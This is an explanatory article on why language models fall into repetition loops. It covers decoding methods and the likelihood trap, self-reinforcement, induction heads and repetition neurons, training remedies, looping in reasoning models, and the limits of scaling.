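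The model was the same in each case, and with plain sampling it looped about as rarely as people do, so most of the looping comes from how the program chooses words from the model's probabilities. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and tuning data improved, then returned in models trained to reason at length before answering.

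### A hundred heads in a row

Part of the explanation has nothing to do with language. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable run is all heads, because heads is the likelier result of every toss. But almost no real run looks like that:

| Heads in the run | Probability of one such run | Number of such runs | Chance of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
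| 100 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 70 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0% |
| 60 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8.1% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0% |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you flip it 100 times, all heads is 11 million times more probable than any particular run with 60 heads. But so many different runs have about 60 heads that you will get between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time.

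A perfect predictor of this coin gives heads a probability of 0.6 at every toss. Sampling from it at temperature 1 produces runs like the coin's. Greedy decoding produces heads forever, which is a repetition loop. At a temperature of 0.1, which the New Mexico group used with Ministral, heads would come up 98% of the time, and 18% of the 100-toss runs would be all heads. A predictor with correct probabilities can therefore produce a loop, and here the decoding method is the only cause.

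The coin example explains why the most probable text is unusual, but not why it would be repetitive. In text, unlike in coin tosses, each token depends on the ones before it. Someone who has just written a sentence twice rarely writes it a third time, and a good predictor would learn this.

### One piece of boilerplate

Suppose 1% of all documents are the same error page, word for word, and the other 99% are spread evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, which is how many 100-token texts there are if each token has 10 options. Each ordinary text has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the error page is about 10⁹⁸ times more probable than any of them. A perfect predictor would produce an ordinary text in 99% of its samples, but its most probable output would be the error page.

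Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out how common such text has to be. Let N good texts share a probability of 1 − ε equally, and let M bad texts share the remaining ε. Each bad text is more probable than each good one if:

ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad outputs, the bad ones become the most probable only when they make up more than a third of the data. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, that share falls to about 8 in 10³⁰. One bad abstract in a trillion would be more than enough, though someone sampling from the model would almost never see one.

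So even a perfect predictor's most probable output can be useless. This becomes more likely as the number of good continuations grows, because each one gets a smaller share of the probability.

The most probable text can also be better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect predictor would average ten misspellings, and only about 1 in 38,000 would have none (the paper gives a far smaller figure, which appears to be a slip). The most probable story would have no misspellings, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any error. The better method therefore depends on the flaws in the training data. Searching for the most probable text can avoid varied flaws that sampling would reproduce, but it can also return bad text if that text is the same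 each time it appears.

### Probable steps and probable texts

Greedy decoding would probably never find the error page. If the page begins with "Sorry" and more documents begin with "The", the program picks "The" and can no longer produce the error page. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that each greedy choice is best only for the next word, so the program can miss a very probable text that begins with a less probable word.

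*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates this with two-token texts. In a similar example with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of the documents that open with the moon-landing prompt continue with one fixed answer, and 60% continue with "Explain" followed by one of three equally common topics. The answer is the most probable continuation, at 40%, while each of the three requests has a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding picks "Explain" as the first word because it has a probability of 60%, so it produces a request that is half as probable as the answer.

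A low temperature has the same limitation. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of individual words before rescaling them, so the chance of "Explain" rises from 60% to 69%. If the program could square the probabilities of whole texts instead, the answer would get 0.16 and the three requests a total of 0.12, so the answer's chance would rise from 40% to 57%.

Finding the most probable whole text is usually too slow to be practical, but Stahlberg and Byrne did it for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so once an unfinished translation is less probable than a complete one already found, their program can discard the unfinished one and all its continuations.

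They used exact search, which always finds the most probable output, on a model that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation 73.6% of the time, and beam search with ten candidates missed it 57.7% of the time, but neither ever produced an empty translation. Because of these misses, greedy decoding and beam search scored 29.3 and 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while exact search scored 2.1.

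Yoshida and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the 7-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA with 1,000 instructions. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the instructions that produced a non-empty output asked for a fact with a single answer. This fits their explanation, because an open-ended request has many good responses, so each one gets very little probability. Some of the non-empty outputs repeated the prompt.

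The model typically gave an immediate ending a probability of about 1 in 9,000. If a similar share of real documents stop at such a point, a perfect predictor's most probable output would also be empty. But when a version of GPT-2 was further trained on short, complete stories, its most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of them. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to prediction error, because the training stories were clean.

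They also used the story model and a translation model to search for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. The results were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, and the most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 1 in 15,000. The empty translation was thus only five to six times as probable as a good one. However, 12 tokens leave little room for a loop to develop.

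These results complicate the usual account of repetition. If adding a token always lowers a text's probability, a page of repeated sentences is less probable than the same page cut short, unless the model is very unlikely to stop there. The most probable text is therefore often very short or empty. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam search on the unicorn story to 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately instead of repeating the name of a university. They also attribute much of the drop in repetition with wider beams to shorter outputs.

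The program tends to fall into a loop when it keeps choosing probable words without stopping. The repeated text may still be far more probable than ordinary text of the same length.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how people's ratings of a text change with its probability. They chose 100 continuations by GPT-2 Large, from very improbable to very probable, and asked 146 people to rate them on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell, which they call the *likelihood trap*. For a text of 30 tokens, ratings therefore peaked at a perplexity of about 7.

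Their examples include three continuations of a news story about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. The least probable is nonsense about blogs and virtue. A sensible one, about the team's players, has a log-probability of −74. The most probable, at −14, finishes its sentence and then copies the opening of the prompt. It is about 10²⁶ times more probable than the sensible one.

One hundred texts from a single model are too few to locate the turning point precisely. In the study, fewer than 0.5% of the model's plain samples were more probable than the turning point. The trap therefore contains a tiny share of the model's total probability, and a program rarely generates text in it unless its decoding method favors probable text.

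### Text with about the expected amount of information

In information theory, the information in a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less probable texts contain more. The entropy is the average information in the texts a source produces. For 100 tosses of the coin, the entropy is 67.3 nats, and a sequence with 60 heads contains that amount. A sequence of all heads contains only 51.1 nats, about eight standard deviations below the average.

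In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose the *expected-information hypothesis*, which holds that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy of human language. Text with much more information is hard to process, and text with much less seems dull.

They tested it with a version of GPT-2 that wrote stories and another model that summarized news articles. People rated human texts and the outputs of several decoding methods. For the stories, the human texts and the best-rated outputs had information close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated outputs often had much less. On average, texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings than those outside that range.

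This is good evidence that text can be too probable, but being near the model's entropy doesn't make a text good. Plain samples average the model's entropy by definition, yet some are incoherent, such as those in which unicorns become cattle. The model's entropy can also differ from that of human language. For GPT-2 Large, human text contained less information than the model's average plain sample. Meister and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and all of it comes from English.

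Greedy text is far outside this range. GPT-2 Large's greedy texts had a perplexity of 1.50, so a 200-token text contains about 81 nats, compared with about 503 for human text of the same length. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious. They expect even larger models to have trouble capturing this if they are trained to predict one word at a time.

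People probably do avoid saying the obvious, and this may affect how much information they put into each sentence, but it isn't needed to explain why the most probable text contains less information. Flips of a coin weighted toward heads involve no such habit, yet a typical run is still much less probable than a run of all heads. Predicting one word at a time isn't an obstacle in principle either, since a perfect predictor works that way too.

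### When more probable text is better

Favoring probable text can help a lot on problems with one right answer. Karan and Du's algorithm repeatedly rewrites a text from a random point and usually keeps the new version if the whole text is more probable. It aims to sample texts in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems with plain sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with this algorithm, which generated about nine times as many tokens as plain sampling.

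They also found that the fourth power gave the best results, and they note that choosing the most probable text is not necessarily best for reasoning.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that such methods don't reach their target distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A simpler method, which generates several texts at once and periodically keeps the most probable ones, gave most of the benefit. Training models to match the target distribution more closely gave inconsistent gains. The benefit seems to come from choosing texts that are already likely under the base model rather than from matching the whole target distribution.

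Zhang and colleagues had tried a similar method on open-ended text, favoring probable whole texts but rejecting any whose probability was past the turning point. It still did worse than methods that adjust probabilities one token at a time. The task plausibly explains why the two studies got different results. A correct solution constrains most of its steps, so probability is a useful sign of quality. It is less useful for a story, which can continue in many equally good ways.

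### Does tuning change the relationship?

In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) used several sampling methods and temperatures to generate text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned with RLHF to be helpful. They then compared each output's probability under the original base model with its score from a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

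More probable single outputs tended to score higher (rank correlation of 0.38), but large collections of more probable text had lower average scores (correlation of −0.93).

The theory of RLHF offers an explanation. Ideally, the tuned model's probability q for a text depends on the base model's probability p and the reward r:

ln q = ln p + r/β + constant

The number β controls how far tuning can move the model from its base. In a large collection of samples from the tuned model q, the average of ln q is almost always close to the negative of q's entropy. The averages of ln p and r/β therefore add up to nearly the same total each time, so if one is higher, the other is lower. This can happen even if individual texts that are more probable usually get higher rewards.

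The proof applies to collections drawn from one distribution, but much of the variation in the experiment came from changing the temperature and sampling method, which changes the distribution. The study also measured quality with a reward model instead of people's ratings, and probability with the base model instead of the tuned one. It shows that favoring probable text can lower quality after tuning, but it does not directly test whether tuned models have their own likelihood trap.

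### What breadth cannot explain

The breadth of human writing can explain why a model rambles, but not why it repeats itself. A model that only spread its probability too widely would produce varied, high-entropy text. In a loop, entropy is low because the next token is almost certain after a few repetitions.

Having many good ways to continue a text contributes indirectly to repetition. They divide the probability among themselves, which makes it easier for one bad continuation to be the most probable. Suppose a story has 100 good continuations, each with a probability of 0.9% (90% in total), and a 2% chance of repeating its last sentence. If we treat each continuation as a single choice, sampling would repeat the sentence once in 50 attempts on average, while greedy decoding would repeat it every time.

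But this doesn't explain why the most probable continuation should be a copy of earlier text instead of a new but commonplace sentence. It also doesn't explain why some loops persist under random sampling. If the chance of a repeat stayed at 2%, three repeats in a row would occur in only 8 of a million attempts. Something else must make copying probable and keep it probable.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations: repetition in the training text, and copying circuits, parts of the trained network that reproduce earlier tokens. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, points out that nobody has established which is right across a wide range of independently trained models. The two could also work together, since a network may learn to copy because its training text is repetitive.

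## What keeps a repetition going once it has started?

Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by writing repetitions into the model's input by hand and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

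Their model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one 100 times. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, an effect they call *self-reinforcement*. The probability rose even for the random strings, though more slowly.

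A small rise in the probability of each token has a large effect on a whole sentence. For a ten-token sentence sampled at temperature 1:

| Probability of each repeated token | Chance of another full repeat | Average number of further repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 99 |

The last column assumes that the probabilities stop rising. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence whenever each repeated token is the most probable one, so a probability of 0.7 for each token is enough for an endless loop. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 also loops once every repeated token reaches a probability of 0.9, because that token is then the only one it can draw.

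Xu and colleagues also found that sentences with a higher initial probability reinforce themselves more strongly. Greedy decoding produces such sentences. In one example, it continued an article about a lunar crater with a sentence placing the South Crater on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over. Plain sampling often draws a different word partway through a copy, so the text no longer matches the earlier sentence. Xu and colleagues think this is why the models He and colleagues tested with sampling recovered so well from their own poor text.

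### Would a perfect predictor do this?

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues put the rate of such repeats at 0.02% in the Wikipedia text. Even a perfect predictor would show self-reinforcement, so it is not simply an error. Once a sentence repeats, the text is more likely to be of a kind that keeps repeating, just as one extra question makes it more likely that the text is a list of questions.

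Suppose one passage in 10,000 comes from a song chorus or a spam page, where each sentence has a 90% chance of being followed by a copy of itself. In all other text the chance is 0.011%. The overall chance of a repeat is then 0.02%. After one repeat, the probability that the passage is the repetitive kind rises from 0.01% to 45%, and the chance of another repeat is about 40%. After a second repeat, the chance of a third is 90%.

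*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* produced a similar effect in a small network that learned to write routes through a graph, some of which went back to the start before reaching the goal. In one version of the training data, one example in 1,000 only went back and forth between two points. As a loop continued, the probability that the network trained on this version would go back again approached 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A tiny amount of looping text can therefore be enough to make loops reinforce themselves, while hardly changing the model's predictions before a loop begins.

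The finding that over 90% of tokens became more probable is not evidence of an error either, because in most of these measurements the input already contained the start of the second copy. If an article has mentioned "the South Crater" once, a human writer who has just written "the South" again will probably write "Crater" too. But people almost never go on to repeat the whole sentence.

Greedy decoding picks one word at a time, so it can repeat a whole sentence without ever selecting that sentence as a unit. It might pick "The" because many sentences begin that way, then "South Crater" because the article is about it. An earlier sentence that began with the same words is then strong evidence for the next word. A good predictor would give most of the probability to new continuations, but that probability is split among many words, so the word from the earlier sentence can still be the most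 probable. Even a perfect predictor might therefore start some loops under greedy decoding, though it seems very unlikely to do so in most texts.

### How a network copies

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and units called neurons, which process the result. Researchers have found both attention heads and neurons that seem to support repetition.

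An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, illustrate this with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", which should continue with "c". The steps are:

1. The current token is "e".
2. The head looks for tokens that came immediately after an earlier "e". It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it.
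3. It finds "c" and directs most of its attention there.
4. It passes this information on, which raises the probability that the next token is "c".

In ordinary text, a word such as "the" has usually been followed by several different words, so its earlier occurrences support different predictions of the next word. In a loop, they all support the same prediction, and each repeat adds another occurrence that supports it. This would produce the kind of rise that Xu and colleagues measured.

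Attention also tends to favor recent text. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model directed most of its attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once a loop had filled the recent text, the repeated tokens received more and more attention, leaving less for any text that might have led the model out of the loop.

Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons with a similar role in four models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts that fell into a loop and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and after the loop began. Only a few neurons became much more active, and the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop continued. In every model, the last layer had the most of these *repetition neurons*, and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak. The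 researchers suggest that the middle group detects repetition and the last group drives the copying.

They then tested whether changing the neurons' activity affected the loops. When they set the repetition neurons to zero where a loop began, up to 25% fewer texts looped, or 35% fewer with the best settings. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had less effect. Making the repetition neurons more active caused loops in texts that had none before. In one of these texts, the model finished its current sentence and then began to copy text from before the change. This suggests that the neurons promote copying and not just common words.

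This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to loops, but they are far from the whole mechanism. About 70% of the loops remained without them, and increasing the activity of random neurons also caused many loops. It is also unclear how the neurons work with induction heads. The two were partly concentrated in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but mostly in different layers in the Pythia and Llama models.

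### How natural loops begin

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the base model Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding and a limit of 300 tokens, 82% of the openings led to a loop, slightly more than the 74% that Holtzman and colleagues found for GPT-2 Large. Pythia's repeated sequences were typically about 25 tokens long.

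The researchers tested whether these natural loops come from the same process as plain copying. For each one, they induced a matching loop with a second prompt that contained only the repeated sequence, written twice. Both prompts led to the same output, but in the natural loops the repeated tokens had high probabilities from the first cycle. In the induced loops, the probabilities started low and jumped once the text contained two copies.

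The attention heads also differed between the two kinds of loop. Two heads favored the repeated token in both, but another favored it strongly only in natural loops, and a fourth only in induced ones. In natural loops, the shared heads' preference for the repeated token peaked abruptly when the text contained two copies. Plausibly, something else produces the first repeat or two and the copying circuits then continue the loop. However, Mahaut and Franzon only measured which tokens each head's output favored and did not switch any heads off, so the loops may not depend on these particular heads.

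One of their examples shows how hard it can be to break a loop once the text contains copies of a line. The prompt advertised a free download of a Justice League film. Under greedy decoding, the model kept repeating a similar line about *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.2 it repeated a different title, and at p = 0.6 it wrote about superhero films with female leads. But when the prompt already contained the *Mortal Kombat* line twice, the model repeated it at every setting, even when sampling removed no tokens.

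Pages of download spam do look like this, so a perfect predictor might also have continued with a list of films, though presumably with more than one film in it. Across all the prompts, Mahaut and Franzon found that sampling was much less effective at ending a loop when the prompt contained more copies.

### Training against repetition

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes repetition to the standard training loss. As evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong, the paper compares the model's most probable next word with the one a human writer used. The model's word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the human's.

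This comparison is weaker evidence of an error than it looks, because a model's most probable choices can be more repetitive than the real text even when all its probabilities are correct, as with the weighted coin. Showing an error would require adding up all the probability the model gives to earlier words and checking whether the average exceeds 49%.

Their training experiment is more convincing. *Unlikelihood training* adds a penalty for giving probability to the wrong repeated words:

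loss = −ln P(correct next word) − α × sum over c of ln(1 − P(c))

Here c is each word already in the text, except the correct next word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a wrong repeated word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01. In a further stage, the model generates greedy continuations, and training penalizes the phrases it repeats.

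The next table shows the share of four-word sequences in greedy text that had already appeared in the same text.

| | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| With the word penalty | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| With both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | |

The three models predict human text almost equally well but differ greatly in how much they repeat, so the standard loss barely reflects the problem, just as it barely reflects small errors in the chance of stopping. Further training of GPT-2 on its own repeated phrases had a similar effect, reducing the share from 50.6% to 4.2%.

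Xu and colleagues then found that unlikelihood training does not remove self-reinforcement. When they fed repeated sentences to models trained this way, the probability of each sentence still rose with every copy. The training seems to make loops less likely to begin without changing what happens once they have begun.

Another method, DITTO, targets self-reinforcement directly. It shows the model artificially repeated sentences and trains it to halve each token's probability with every further copy. After this training, the probabilities fell quickly as a sentence repeated. Yet 2.9% of the sentences in the model's greedy outputs were still duplicates, compared with 14.5% after standard training and 0.05% after unlikelihood training with both penalties. Removing self-reinforcement therefore doesn't eliminate all duplicates, and most loops can be avoided without removing it.

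The unlikelihood model repeated itself less, but Xu and colleagues say its outputs were usually unrelated to the opening they were meant to continue. People preferred DITTO's greedy text in 65% of comparisons.

### The text or the network?

Finding parts of a network that copy doesn't settle whether the training text or the network itself is mainly to blame for loops.

According to Vera Zúñiga, an early theory that finds the cause in the text comes from Fu and colleagues (2021), who blame *high-inflow words*. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. If each of 5,000 words has a 10% chance of being followed by "the", they contribute 500 to the inflow of "the". In this theory, the text repeats because it keeps returning to high-inflow words.

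The theory assumes that a model predicts the next word from only the current one. Under that assumption, greedy decoding must eventually loop. The vocabulary is finite, so some word must come up again, and everything that followed it before will follow it again. Even a perfect predictor would loop under this limit. But real models use much more of the text, and the effect of each extra copy in Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that the earlier text matters.

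Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue for a simpler cause, the ordinary repetition in human writing. They sorted each of five text collections by how often word pairs recurred, split it into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

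The more repetitive parts may have differed in other ways, such as subject or style, so Li and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. Their method, *repetition dropout*, randomly hides repeated phrases from the attention heads during training. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen words hidden. These are the shares of repeated word pairs in the greedy outputs:

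| Training text | Standard training | Random words hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal documents | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Webpages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

This is the strongest evidence that repetition in the training text matters, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result. But the method only stops the model from using one occurrence of a word to predict the next. The text is just as repetitive, and the model still has to predict the repeated words. The experiment therefore shows that loops depend on learning to copy, which people who blame copying circuits would also expect.

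Copying also helps the model predict text. On Wikipedia text, repetition dropout raised the perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. When Li and colleagues examined 300 repetitions in human text, about half were grammatical words such as articles and conjunctions, and about a quarter were words related to the subject. Hiding the earlier occurrence clearly lowered the model's probability for the subject words but not for the others. A perfect predictor would copy subject words too, because people keep using the same names and terms. The model probably errs when it copies whole sentences where a person would repeat only a name.

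The same study helps explain why Fu and colleagues' remedy, which merges pairs of high-inflow words into single units, had some effect. Li and colleagues found that it worked about as well when they merged only the pairs that repeated, which involved 8% of the training words instead of 31%. When they merged the same number of random high-inflow pairs, the output was more repetitive than with standard training. This suggests that the remedy works by reducing repetition in the training text, regardless of the words' inflow.

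Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models by giving each one two random tokens, then repeatedly adding the most probable next token and dropping the oldest, so that the input was always two tokens long. Zúñiga measured the share of runs, across 96 random starts, that ended with a single token repeating forever.

The result was 43% for Pythia-160m and 5% for GPT-Neo-125m, though both are transformers of similar size trained on The Pile. Larger and smaller Pythia models scored between 37% and 80%, while GPT-Neo models stayed at 5% or below up to 2.7 billion parameters. Runs in both families often reached a line-break token, which Pythia then repeated indefinitely while GPT-Neo went on to other tokens. Neither the training text nor the number of parameters can explain this difference. Vera Zúñiga does not identify the cause, but notes that the models also differed in their optimizer, the order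 of their data and their tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), among other things.

The measure is very narrow. A model with a two-token context cannot copy a 25-token sequence, so the procedure can't reproduce the kind of loop that Mahaut and Franzon studied. When Vera Zúñiga extended the context to 16 tokens, the share fell to zero in four of the six models tested. Adding nine tokens before the random start could also change the result completely.

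The comparison has other limits, which the paper states. Pythia was the only family trained on The Pile that showed the effect, so the difference could come from something unusual about Pythia. Nobody has shown that the measure predicts repetition in generated text. A comparison of finished models also cannot refute experiments that changed the training, such as Li and colleagues'.

The evidence for the role of the text is much better, but it comes mostly from small models trained for the purpose. It does not show how much the choice of network and training method adds.

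### Does later training remove the tendency?

Instruction-tuned models seem to loop less than base models, and Li and colleagues tested why. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three sets of instructions and responses. The first was Alpaca, a standard set with little repetition. They built the second from Wikipedia text and mixed the two to make the third. The last column shows the share of repeated word pairs in the models' outputs.

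| Further training | Repetition in the training examples | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Training on instructions and responses is not enough by itself to reduce repetition, since the model trained on the Wikipedia set repeated more than the base model. Li and colleagues attribute Alpaca's effect to the low repetition in its text. This is plausible, but Alpaca differs from Wikipedia text in other ways that could matter. They also tested larger base models from the OPT family and found that repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot.

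Loops have returned in reasoning models, which are a harder test. *Wait, Wait, Wait...* tested several of these models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition, with 20 attempts at each problem, and counted an attempt as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of attempts, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. The ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 looped far less than their reasoning versions. Sampling with more randomness made loops rarer in every reasoning model tested.

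OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on text written by QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its attempts with greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned to predict the larger one's text perfectly, both would have had the same probabilities and looped equally often. Most of the smaller model's loops must therefore come from errors in learning, not from greedy decoding alone.

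*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* suggests how such errors could lead to loops. Suppose that at some point the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30%. If the smaller model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it gives each 14%. Restating the problem is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. Under greedy decoding, the smaller model then restates the problem every time.

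In this case the model divides probability among continuations because it hasn't learned which one is right, not because many are good. A perfect predictor would take the correct step. The researchers reproduced the effect with a version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, in which the first step is hard to learn. With greedy decoding, the network often went back and forth near the start. It reached the goal in only 5% of cases, whereas choosing one of the five paths at random would have succeeded in 20%.

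They also examined a failed attempt in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each pair of letters was in alphabetical order. They cut the text just before the final loop and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a useful insight into the problem, compared with one of the smaller model's. The smaller model rarely found a way to make progress, and self-reinforcement then made the loop harder to leave.

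Duan and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long divisions, square roots and logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of outputs that ended up repeating digits or sentences.

| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 20.6 | 0.2 |
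| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, base | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 25.0 | 0.0 |

Duan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. So the base models' low rates for sentences don't contradict the 82% that Mahaut and Franzon found.

Loops of digits were common in all three kinds of model, but some may be closer to running on than to the loops discussed so far. The decimals of a fraction can repeat forever, so a model that keeps writing them is doing the arithmetic correctly but failing to stop. Duan and colleagues counted a loop only when the repeated digits ran for more than 500 tokens, and no problem asked for more than 500 digits.

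Sentence loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. They often began after a run of sentences starting with words such as "But" and "Wait", in which the model kept trying to correct itself. The model was already rephrasing the same ideas before it began to copy itself exactly. In models with enough loops to test, a detector that used the network's internal activity predicted 64% to 76% of these loops, typically about 40 sentences before the exact repetition. It also falsely flagged 24% to 34% of normal outputs. Self-reinforcement can explain why the copying continues, but the problem seems to start earlier, when the model stops making progress.

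Of the two studies of reasoning models, *Wait, Wait, Wait...* found that larger models in the same family loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping. Part of the reason may be that loops of sentences and loops of digits change in opposite directions as models get larger. From the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, sentence loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, while digit loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%.

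Even recent instruction-tuned models can loop without being asked to reason. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When the smallest model was asked to name the 88 constellations at a temperature of 0.7, it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one of those seven, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all the constellation Volans.

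Lazaridis and colleagues then permanently changed some of each network's neurons. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single neuron stopped the loops on the original prompts. Another model needed changes to three neurons, and the largest needed 1,062. On new prompts and random seeds, the changes reduced loops across the four models from 46 to 12 out of 384 attempts. But the neurons that seemed most important varied from one loop to another, even for the same prompt, and the researchers conclude that they have not found a universal circuit for loops.

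When the two larger models could write for longer, some attempts failed differently, using thousands of tokens to revisit a fact the model apparently could not recall, rewording it each time instead of copying it exactly. Editing a few neurons can suppress copying, but it can't supply a fact the model can't recall, such as the name of a constellation. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) similarly describe repetition as something models fall back on when they lack the knowledge to continue.

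## Why does a larger base model not cure this?

Larger models predict text better, but better prediction can only remove failures caused by bad prediction. If a small model lists questions because its training documents do, a larger one will learn to list them about as often as the documents do.

### What scale can reduce

With P for the training text and Q for the model, as before, any text x satisfies:

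−ln Q(x) = −ln P(x) + ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The expected loss is the average of the left-hand side over texts from P. On the right, the first term averages to the entropy of the text and the second to the KL divergence between the text and the model:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

For every model, the loss is exactly the entropy of the data plus the divergence between the data distribution and the model's distribution Q, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes. More parameters or more training change only Q, and so only the divergence. If training succeeds, the divergence goes to zero and the loss approaches the entropy of the data, according to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026).

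Take the earlier invented example, in which 70% of documents follow a request with another request and 30% follow it with an answer:

| Model | Another request | Answer | Expected loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Larger | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| What a user wants | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 | 0.61 | 2.62 |

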